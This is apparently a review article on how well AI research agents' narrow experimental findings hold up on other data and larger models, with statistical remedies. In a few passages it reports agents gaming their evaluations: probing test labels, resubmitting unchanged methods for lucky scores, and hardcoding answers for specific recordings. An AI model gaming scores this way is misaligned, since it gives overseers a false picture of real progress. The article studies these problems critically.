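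A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a plan is too narrow, because the scores mainly reflect agreement with the original paper. One paper tested a coding agent on 500 software problems and compared it with two rival systems. GPT-5.2's plan used those problems plus two related sets, with five rival systems, but scored 3 out of 5 for datasets. Qwen3-Max's plan for a paper on generating songs, however, was too narrow. The original paper trained a model on about 100,000 hours of music and compared it with eight systems, while Qwen3-Max proposed no training, only a test on 200 songs against three baselines.

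A plan can match a published one and still not produce enough evidence, because many human papers rely on only a few runs. The scoring rules have no item for repeats or seeds, so a plan with one run per method could earn full marks. Liu and colleagues found good agreement between GPT-5.2's scores and a human expert's, but they had kept adjusting the scoring instructions until the two agreed, so the reported agreement is higher than it would be on new plans.

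Broadening the plans also added no experimental work, because nobody had to run them. An agent with a limited budget has to decide which parts to keep, and The AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper kept very little of its original plan. The models in this study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current models.

### More efficient than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that the best current model chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. Models and experts worked on the same eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. The 24 experts, at least two per problem, worked through the same coding agent with the same limits. The best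 expert attempt on each problem was the baseline.

They measured efficiency with a compute multiplier:

multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs

Both times are for reaching the same score, which is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach their best score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead in final scores was much smaller, as it improved on a deliberately weak baseline by 1.14 times as much as the expert did. The multiplier's interval is wide mainly because results differ between problems, often by orders of magnitude, so giving each model more than six runs per problem would have helped little. An agent that runs ten seeds on one dataset faces the same difficulty.

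The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Its multiplier was nevertheless 1.7, although the interval (0.75 to 3.70) is wide enough that it may have been less efficient than the experts.

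### Why efficiency doesn't require breadth

Skipping repeats probably hurt the models' results little because the scores were fairly stable. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. The typical error from seed noise was about a fifth as large as the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Most large improvements would therefore have been real, and a repeat would have used GPU time that the agent could have spent on another idea.

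The goal also did not require agents to test whether their results held more broadly. In an example problem that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but did not use, the agent selects 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. The model's design and the random seed are fixed, and the score is the trained model's average loss on test text in those languages. An agent gains nothing from checking whether its selection would also suit a larger model or a tenth language, and a trick that works only for this model still improves the score.

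The bank example shows how far the two goals can diverge. Suppose the agent has 100 paired runs, each comparing a variant of easy-first training with the baseline. It can try 100 variants once each on the bank's complaints with the bank's usual model, or it can try 10 variants on each of 10 datasets, using a different model for each dataset and including the bank's own dataset and model. The variances are the same as before, but the variants' true average gains now also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The table gives the winning variant's expected gains in percentage points.

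| | 100 variants, one dataset and model | 10 variants, ten datasets and models |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the agent measures | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| True gain on the bank's complaints with the usual model | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| True average gain over all datasets and models | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If the score is accuracy on the bank's complaints, the narrow search is about three times as good, and most of the gain it finds is real. But if the agent writes that the variant it finds improves language models in general by 3.6 points, it overstates the average gain more than eightfold. The broad search finds a variant that is slightly better in general and overstates its average gain by less than a factor of two.

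So a multiplier of 2.3 is consistent with the weak papers in the audits. Jaffe and Sherburn scored each submission on test data that the models never saw, but that data came from the same distribution as the validation data. They also did not ask the models to state a conclusion or decide how general it was. They point out that their problems are deliberately easy to check and that the models did not choose them.

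The models also attempted less tidy versions of four of the problems, without validation data or scores. They were told only that a hidden score existed, so they had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had still worked with the scores, so the lower multipliers also understate how the models would compare with experts given as little information.

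Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 usually set aside part of its training data, and its results on those sets often predicted the hidden score poorly.

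## Narrow findings by agents retested on other data and larger models

An agent trying to raise its score on one dataset does not need to test its findings elsewhere, but they may still transfer. In 2026, several groups retested such findings on other data or larger models. Most of their agents were improving a fixed score rather than writing papers, so the retests are good evidence about how well the results of a narrow search transfer, but weaker evidence about the conclusions that agents write.

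### Weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of agents that Anthropic assigned to the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes many mistakes. (This is not the Wen whose group compared optimizers.) The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

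The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

"Student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak teacher's labels, "teacher" is the weak model's own score, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Both judged which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on this task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

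The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a development set. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it disqualified the entries that gamed the setup. The best of many noisy scores would still be somewhat too high, so the retests are better evidence.

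For the first retest, the researchers took two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the student has to judge whether an answer is correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was half the original but still double the human-tuned methods' score. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results worse on coding. It relied on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much poorer for code.

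So both methods transferred to one new task, and one of them to the other. All these tests used the same two Qwen models.

Each task in the study had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one from a different source or difficulty level. When agents searched directly on mathematics and coding, they found shortcuts that worked on both sets, such as relying on the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem is usually right. A method can therefore pass a test on data from another source if that data has the same flaw.

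### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The second retest applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system and a new dataset of chatbot replies. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's shorter account describes the Sonnet 4 experiment as a test of the agents' most effective method. The technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues identifies the tested method as a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. If the technical account is right, nobody tried the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

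The method they did try corrects the teacher's labels by prompting the strong model to choose between two replies and using the strength of its preference, among other clues, to estimate which labels are wrong. Sonnet 4's base model showed preferences between the production replies that were too slight to correct much. The researchers suspect that they prompted it poorly, since they made it answer with a single letter and never let it reason first. They also conclude more broadly that agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models they were found on.

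This test could easily have missed a modest gain. A gain of 0.5 points is non-significant only if its standard error is at least 0.26 points. With a standard error that large, a true gain of 0.5 would reach significance no more than half the time, and 80% power would require a true gain of at least 0.7. Neither account gives the size of the noise, so the standard error could be much larger and the power much lower. However, the 0.5 came from the best of several configurations, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

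The points are also not on the PGR scale, so one can't calculate how much of the original effect remained. Because the model, dataset and training system all changed together, one can't tell which of them contributed to the failure. The failure is reasonable evidence that the method does not carry over without further work, but not that it has no value for large models.

### Ten alignment failures

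Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommended letting agents search on several datasets at once. An Anthropic follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did so. Agents were given ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU, so the individual experiments were still small.

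The measure was much broader than before. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks from different sources, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing a single benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For each behaviour, they hid one further benchmark from the agents.

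The winning methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no real effect there, the chance of ten wins would be about one in a thousand.

The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, for example Microsoft's Phi instead of Meta's Llama. The hidden benchmark used to test the larger models was not fully independent, because the researchers had already used it to pick the best-scoring of the leading methods. Petri, a tool that holds multi-turn conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, was a more independent test because nobody had used it to choose these methods. On Petri, the trained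 models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

When the agents in this study optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, but the same kind of agent found methods that did generalize when it optimized several.

The comparisons are with untrained models, which are easy to beat, and an existing safety method might have done as well on the hidden benchmarks. The researchers also compared the agents with 28 experienced people, whose best ideas scored lower on all seven behaviours they worked on. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

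Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

The study's largest model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on it. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This was a new search on a large model, so it is not evidence that findings from small models transfer to large ones. The agent was also optimizing the Petri score directly this time, so the 65% is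 a development score, and it is the highest of more than 50 results.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch is narrower than either Anthropic study. According to VentureBeat, it uses a single 630-line training script and runs of about five minutes each, and the agent keeps a change only if the validation loss falls. In one overnight session of 126 runs, the loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

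The agent kept about 20 of the 700 changes it tried in the two-day session. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent found them on a 12-layer model and that they carried over to a 24-layer one. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on a project that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned.

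This is evidence of transfer, since the search used neither the larger model nor the training-time measure. But it applies only to the 20 changes as a package, because a dozen of them could have produced the entire 11% saving while the others did nothing. Both models also came from the same codebase, and human-designed Transformer modifications did best in the codebase where researchers had developed them.

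At least one change that the agent kept had helped only by luck. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread noticed that the last improvement in a published plot of the agent's progress came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. adlrocha reports in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying "These things are fragile." The new seed was among the changes that did not help again.

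How many of the other gains were noise depends on the setup. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) repeated runs in a similar loop and put the noise at 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte. The overnight improvement of 0.028 was more than 50 times that. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.038 in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, which is larger than the overnight improvement. A small desktop computer completes much less training in five minutes, which may be why its results vary so much more. An agent that used one setup's noise estimate in the other would be off by a factor of about a hundred.

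*Who Moved the Frontier?* also cites an estimate that a single-seed check would accept about one useless change in seven. The estimate is based on 693 runs of unchanged code on a similar training benchmark. At that rate, 700 useless changes would have produced about 100 false improvements. Karpathy's agent kept only about 20 changes, so either its check was less noisy or most of its changes did harm.

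According to VentureBeat, a user raised a concern with Karpathy that hundreds of experiments on one validation set will gradually fit the model to that set. The transfer to the larger model suggests that such fitting did not produce most of the gain.

### New dates at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain was due to the particular test data. They ran more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks, using versions of this loop on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system.

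In the first system, the agents developed a way of representing books so that a customer's next purchase would be among the six books nearest to an earlier one. Engineers had reached a success rate of 3.79% after four weeks of manual work, and the agents reached 6.90%. The researchers then tested the final model on purchases from 11 different dates. The success rate averaged 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and 6.90% was the highest of the 11 results.

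Nearly a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when the date changed, which is what a selection effect would produce. If the engineers' method would have done equally well on the other dates, the rest is still large, about 1.6 times their rate. But a new date is a mild change, since the catalogue, task and model stayed the same.

The second system sorts books into a hierarchy of groups, and its score measures how similar the books in each group are. The agent found several design choices early on, such as a deeper network, and the team retested each on more data before keeping it. The best score was 0.691 in the first phase and 0.692 with more data, so these choices still worked.

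The score was a poor guide because the agent raised it by creating more and smaller groups, until many contained a single book and nobody could have browsed them. The team added limits and further measures, but none of the 15 runs met all three of its criteria for a usable hierarchy. Retesting the choices on more data would not have exposed this problem, because small groups score well there too. Chandran and colleagues had not yet compared either system's scores with customers' behaviour, although trials were under way.

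### Memorised answers in recitation data

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows what an agent may do when there is no wider test. The study used 258 recordings from an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The agent had to write a program that reads a rough automatic transcript, decides which verses the person recited and divides the text between those verses. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each made three attempts.

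In the first experiment, the agents were scored on the same recordings they worked with. Codex's average error score was 0.007, about a tenth of Claude Code's 0.078. But Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, many of them answers for particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none.

In the second experiment, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, told both agents about them, and stopped printing the correct answers in error reports. The table gives the error scores, where lower is better.

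| Attempt | 151 development recordings | 107 held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 |

The memorised answers disappeared, but every program still did worse on new recordings. Two of Codex's programs had about ten times the error, and Codex lost the clear lead it had on the development recordings.

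Its second program's score looks very poor because the program failed to reject one of the only two held-out recordings that contained something other than recitation, which carried a 0.5 penalty. Without the rejection part of the score, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121. This surprised Askarbekuly and colleagues, who had expected Codex's programs to transfer worse. With three attempts each, the difference could be chance, but heavy tuning on the development recordings evidently did little harm.

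The best program now runs in the app. Its held-out error is 0.079, against 0.760 for the program it replaced, which people had developed over months. Most of that difference again comes from a single recording, because the old program also accepted something that was not recitation. Without that mistake, the old program's error would be 0.26, so the new program's error would be about a third of the old one's rather than a tenth. The researchers also picked the best program by its held-out score, which makes that score look slightly better than it should, but the old program had an advantage too, because it had been tuned on about 20 of the same recordings.

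### Athanor and the hidden twin tasks

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported the most ambitious search in this group. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours turning Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw language model, into a useful assistant. The development score was an average over six tasks: mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, instruction following and household chores in a text-based simulation. Each task had a counterpart, unknown to the agents, that tested the same ability with different material, such as later mathematics contests.

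| Model | Development tasks | Hidden twins |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| Agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen's own assistant version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The agents' model and the version from Qwen's developers both score 19 points lower on the twins, so the twins are harder. The agents' gain over the developers' version was about the same on both sets. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have mistaken the drop for overfitting.

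Zhou and colleagues also measured how much choosing lucky results inflated the scores. The agents re-evaluated 23 of their best models, and 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average later. The typical excess was only 0.4 points, which is trivial next to a gain of 51 points but would matter in a comparison with the developers' version, where the difference is less than a point.

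The two models had different strengths, which the averages don't show. The agents' model scored much higher on the simulated chores (95.6 against 81.8 on the development task) and much lower on logic (63.0 against 79.5). Without the chores, its average would be below that of the developers' version by 1.8 points on the development tasks and 1.2 on the hidden twins. The agents had used examples from this simulation to train their model, and the hidden twin consisted of other kinds of chore in the same simulation, so it was a less demanding test than a new mathematics contest. The study used only one base model, and whether the same training recipe would suit a larger one is unknown.

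### The case for searching small and confirming widely

Defenders of small experiments can cite these results in support of testing ideas in two stages. Most ideas fail, so testing every one thoroughly would waste most of the budget. Testing each idea first on one small model removes many of the failures, and testing the few that remain more widely catches those that only looked good by luck. Mistakes in the first stage waste computing time but don't end up in the conclusion.

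The bank example supports this. Instead of using all 100 paired runs for either the narrow or the broad search, the agent could split them. It would try 50 variants once each on the bank's complaints, then test the best five on ten other datasets, each with a different model. The table shows the winner's true average gain across all datasets and models, in percentage points.

| Plan | Winner's true average gain |
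|---|---|
| 100 variants on one dataset and model | 0.4 |
| 10 variants on ten datasets and models | 0.6 |
| 50 variants on one, then the best 5 on ten others | 0.7 |

The two-stage plan does best, even though its first stage is very noisy. The winner would still show a gain of about 1.0 on the wide test, because the agent also uses that test to choose among the five. An unbiased figure would require a third set of data, which is how Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri.

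The advantage depends on the preliminary test being informative. If results on the bank's complaints were unrelated to the average gain, the first stage would pick five variants at random, and the two-stage plan would yield about 0.4. *GitSwarm* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, shows that a preliminary test can become less informative during a project. In the first 72 hours, 15 of the 17 ideas that the agents promoted from a small model to the full-size one improved the larger model. In a later extension, only one of eight did, and several made it worse. A change that large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0005 if the ideas are independent).

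The likely reason is that the easy improvements came first. By the end, several steps changed the loss by about as much as a new seed did, which was 0.010. Some ideas also helped the plain model but not one that already contained the earlier improvements. A team that checked only its first few promoted ideas would have trusted the small model for too long.

An agent may also fail to retest its findings when it moves to new data or a larger model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study from August 2026, describes an agent that tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, then moved to one with 22 million on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The agent carried over its old settings without rechecking them until a person prompted it, and at least three turned out to be wrong for the new model and dataset.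 Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 on CIFAR-100. The reversal is less convincing for label smoothing, which makes the training labels less absolute. It had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, and a difference that small could be noise.

Retesting only the winners of a small-scale test on other data and larger models can't recover good ideas that the first test rejected. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed with their small models, but they think the approaches might work with more capable ones.

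The single-benchmark comparison by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is the hardest result to reconcile with the argument. If a search on one benchmark yields nothing that generalizes, the wide test will prevent a false conclusion but leave the team with nothing to report. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's successful search used small models and short training runs, but it covered several benchmarks from the start. Athanor's agents similarly had to improve six abilities at once. Searching with small models and short runs has worked well in these studies, while searching on a single measure has had mixed results. Autoresearch is the main example of a search on a single score that produced transferable gains, and its score, the loss on general text, probably reflects more of a model's abilities than a typical benchmark does.

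### How many findings survived

The table classifies each finding by its worst result in a wider test.

| Finding | Wider test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best weak-to-strong method | Mathematics and coding | Shrank: 0.97 to 0.94 and 0.47 |
| Second weak-to-strong method | Mathematics and coding | Vanished on coding |
| Label-correction method | Claude Sonnet 4 | No detectable gain |
| Ten methods against alignment failures | Hidden benchmarks and larger models | All ten survived |
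| About 20 autoresearch changes, as a package | Larger model | Survived |
| Autoresearch's new seed | Another session | Vanished |
| Amazon's book representations | Other dates | Shrank by about a quarter |
| Amazon's design choices for grouping books | More data | Survived |
| Recitation programs | New recordings | Shrank: errors rose |
| Athanor's assistant model | Hidden twin tasks | Survived |

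If the ten alignment methods are counted separately, 13 of the 19 findings held up, three shrank, and three vanished or became too small to detect. That is better than the weak papers in the audits might suggest, but ten of the 13 come from a single study, which had an unusually broad search and compared its methods with untrained models. Those ten count as holding up because they still beat the untrained models, though some of their gains may have shrunk. The other nine findings split evenly among the three outcomes.

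The smaller changes in *GitSwarm* would add 16 that helped at full size and nine that did not. The case study lists the three image-classifier settings because they reversed, so they can't be included in any rate.

These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents' narrow findings hold up in general. Teams are more likely to publish a system that worked, and Anthropic, Amazon and ByteDance (where most of the Athanor team works) were testing agents they had set up themselves. Both could make the findings look more reliable than they are. But the teams also chose what to retest, usually the best result of a long search. Selection inflates such results the most, so they may have shrunk more than an average finding would. The studies don't show which bias is stronger.

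All of these agents also had a program that scored their work, and a person or a fixed procedure arranged most of the wider tests. An agent that writes a paper after one small experiment has neither. None of these studies retested the conclusions of such papers, such as the 58 that Zhang and colleagues flagged as underpowered, on more datasets and models.

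## Ways to widen the evidence, and how well they have worked

People arranged most of the wider tests in these studies. Developers can also build such checks into an agent's scaffold, and conferences can ask for them. Most remedies address too few seeds, too few test items or selection effects, and only a few add a dataset or a model.

| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
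| Two-stage testing | Datasets and models, for the finalists | Case reports only |
| Required repeat runs | Seeds | One large trial with no control group |
| Stricter rules for keeping a change | Test items, selection effects | Controlled tests on agents that edit prompts |
| Sequential tests | Selection effects, and sometimes datasets | Controlled tests outside machine learning |
| Limits on validation queries | Selection effects | Controlled test on eight datasets |
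| Withheld data and models | Whatever differs in the withheld set | Several retests, few with a control |
| Thresholds registered in advance | Selection effects | No controlled test |
| Required logs and code | Selection effects | Controlled test of auditors, not of agents |
| Matching claims to tests | The claim, not the experiment | No controlled test |

### Screening first and testing widely later

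Suppose an agent has 40 ideas. Testing all of them on five datasets with two models takes 400 paired runs. Trying each idea once and retesting only the best four on five new datasets with two models takes 40 + 4 × 5 × 2 = 80 runs.

The table compares these plans using the variances from the bank example and a standard deviation of half a point in true average gain across ideas.

| Plan | Paired runs | Winner's true average gain |
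|---|---|---|
| All 40 ideas tested widely | 400 | 0.68 |
| 40 ideas tried once, best four tested widely | 80 | 0.59 |
| Only eight ideas, all tested widely | 80 | 0.45 |

Screening delivers most of the gain with a fifth of the compute, but the best idea reaches the second stage only about three times in ten. Running ten seeds per idea in the first stage would add 360 runs and hardly change that. Trying each idea on two datasets, with a different model on each dataset, adds only 40 runs and raises the chance to nearly four in ten.

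The second stage is also too small to support a general claim. Its standard error is 0.62 points, and the winner's measured gain would average about 1.1 points, almost twice its true gain.

Screening can also be biased against certain kinds of ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that searched for better optimizers. The agents did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate before judging a new optimizer, and one agent stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling. Prime Intellect suspects that some of the abandoned ideas deserved longer tests. Running more seeds would not have helped, because every run would have used the same poor settings.

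### Repeat runs and the NanoGPT speedrun

The agents were competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the main version, in which entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text in the shortest time. The loss varies from run to run, so entrants must submit enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average is no higher than 3.28. If the noise level is known, an entry that beats the target by one standard deviation needs six runs, and one that beats it by half a standard deviation needs 22.

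The organisers waive this requirement for changes that only make the code run faster, since those should not affect the loss. A contestant later tested several such records and found that two averaged 3.281, just missing the target. Two others probably missed it as well. Jordan thought the cause was a change he had made while re-timing an older record, and let all four stand. Checking whether the loss had changed would have taken only a few repeat runs.

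The rule does not account for failed attempts, and about one in 100 entries whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck. It also covers only one model and one dataset. Jordan and colleagues accept that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale, but they scaled up an early version to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark. This took $233 in compute, compared with $576 for the earlier replication.

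Prime Intellect's agents worked on a version of the contest that fixes everything except the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of time. Claude Code and Codex made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. One of its earlier results, at 2,950 steps, was based on 31 runs. At the average GPU time per run, those 31 runs would have taken about 43 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of the total.

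The requirement seems to have stopped at least one weak claim, since Claude Code's log records a 3,025-step result that did not exceed the noise threshold. However, people intervened about 100 times, and there was no comparison group of agents working without the requirement.

### Stricter rules for keeping a change

An agent that keeps every change with a better score will keep some that scored better only by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this with small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. When the models chose between versions using the same 16 test items throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

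Larger test sets made the scores more accurate but did not always produce better instructions. As the number of items increased, the true gains grew on question classification but not on maths.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for keeping a new version. One chose the best version on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Another shrank each measured gain according to how noisy the current scores were and how large the true gains had been in a pilot. Over a whole run, neither did better than keeping any version that scored higher. This may be because a lucky version's inflated score is hard to beat, which makes the simple rule stricter once such a version is in place.

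*TAME* (2026) reports that stricter rules for accepting new prompts led to smaller gains in a similar experiment. Keeping every improvement raised the test score by 0.44. The gain was 0.04 to 0.10 smaller under four rules that judged each new prompt on fresh items, with a margin of two standard errors.

Both experiments tested prompts, which take much less compute to evaluate than training methods do. The results suggest that strict rules are more useful for reporting a gain than for finding one. In Hu and Tang's study, scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

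Some rules also require a minimum gain, so that an agent can't accumulate improvements too small to matter. The *record submissions* page for another training contest requires an improvement of 0.005 nats (a unit of loss) as well as p < 0.01. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues had the main agent loop keep a change only if it beat the previous best by a set percentage. They did not measure the threshold's effect.

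### Sequential tests and POPPER

A significance test is normally valid only if the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. An agent that keeps testing until something is significant will eventually get a significant result even if nothing works. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that lets an agent decide after each test whether to continue, while still limiting false positives.

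One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and another tests it, producing a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. If the hypothesis is false, each e-value averages at most 1, regardless of the earlier results. The tests are then like a series of fair or losing bets. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, which corresponds to α = 0.1.

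In one example, the hypothesis was that a particular gene regulates an immune signal, and α was 0.1. The first test gave p = 1, which with κ = 0.5 is an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but judging by the final product, it seems to have counted as an e-value of 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to about 31, above the threshold of 10.

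The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the hypothesis and the agent designs it without having seen the data it will use. POPPER therefore uses a language model to reject irrelevant tests, and shows the designing agent only the names and descriptions of the data columns.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on existing data from biology, economics and other fields, shuffling the columns to create false hypotheses. With the permitted rate of false acceptances set at 10%, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, accepted 17% to 31% of the false ones. Without its relevance check, POPPER accepted as many as 34% of them. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. The mathematics therefore does not prevent errors when an agent designs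 or carries out the tests badly.

POPPER does not ensure that a finding holds across datasets. Suppose an agent tests easy-first training on four datasets and gets p = 0.000025 on one and p = 1 on the others. The e-values are 100, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 12.5, enough to pass. The agent can reject the hypothesis that the method has no effect on any of the datasets, but there was no sign that it helps on three of the four.

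Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, proposes a rule that requires a change to succeed in every environment on a list fixed in advance. The rule uses the smallest e-value across those environments instead of the product. To save data, it tests a change in the next environment only after the change has passed in the current one. The threshold also adjusts for the number of changes already tested. Without that adjustment, the probability of at least one false acceptance was 99.9% after 500 useless changes.

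Guo simulated searches with two environments, where some changes helped in one but did harm in the other. About 62% of the changes accepted by a sequential test that used only the first environment did not help in both. The new rule accepted no such changes in 5,000 simulated searches, but it accepted only 20% to 25% of the truly good ones. A simpler rule that used the average gains in both environments accepted 87% of the truly good changes, with an error rate of 3.4%, and ended with a better score in the second environment (0.71 against 0.66). In this setup, most of the benefit came from adding the second environment rather than from the stricter test. Guo has not tried the new rule on research agents.

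*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes building a related method, LORD, into the software that runs an agent's experiments. LORD limits the share of reported findings that are false by adjusting each new significance threshold based on earlier discoveries. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that this works under stated conditions. The proof concerns selection across many hypotheses, so an agent could meet its conditions with a single dataset.

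### Limits on validation queries

An agent that sees hundreds of validation scores can gradually fit its method to that one set of data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed an algorithm for competition leaderboards that releases less information:

1. Set the best loss so far, R, to infinity, and choose a step size η.
2. Receive a model and calculate its loss L on the validation data.
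3. If L is less than R − η, set R to L, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise leave R unchanged.
4. Show the competitor R, and return to step 2 for the next model.

A competitor learns something new only after improving on their best previous loss by at least η. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, that can happen only about 1/η times, however many models the competitor submits.

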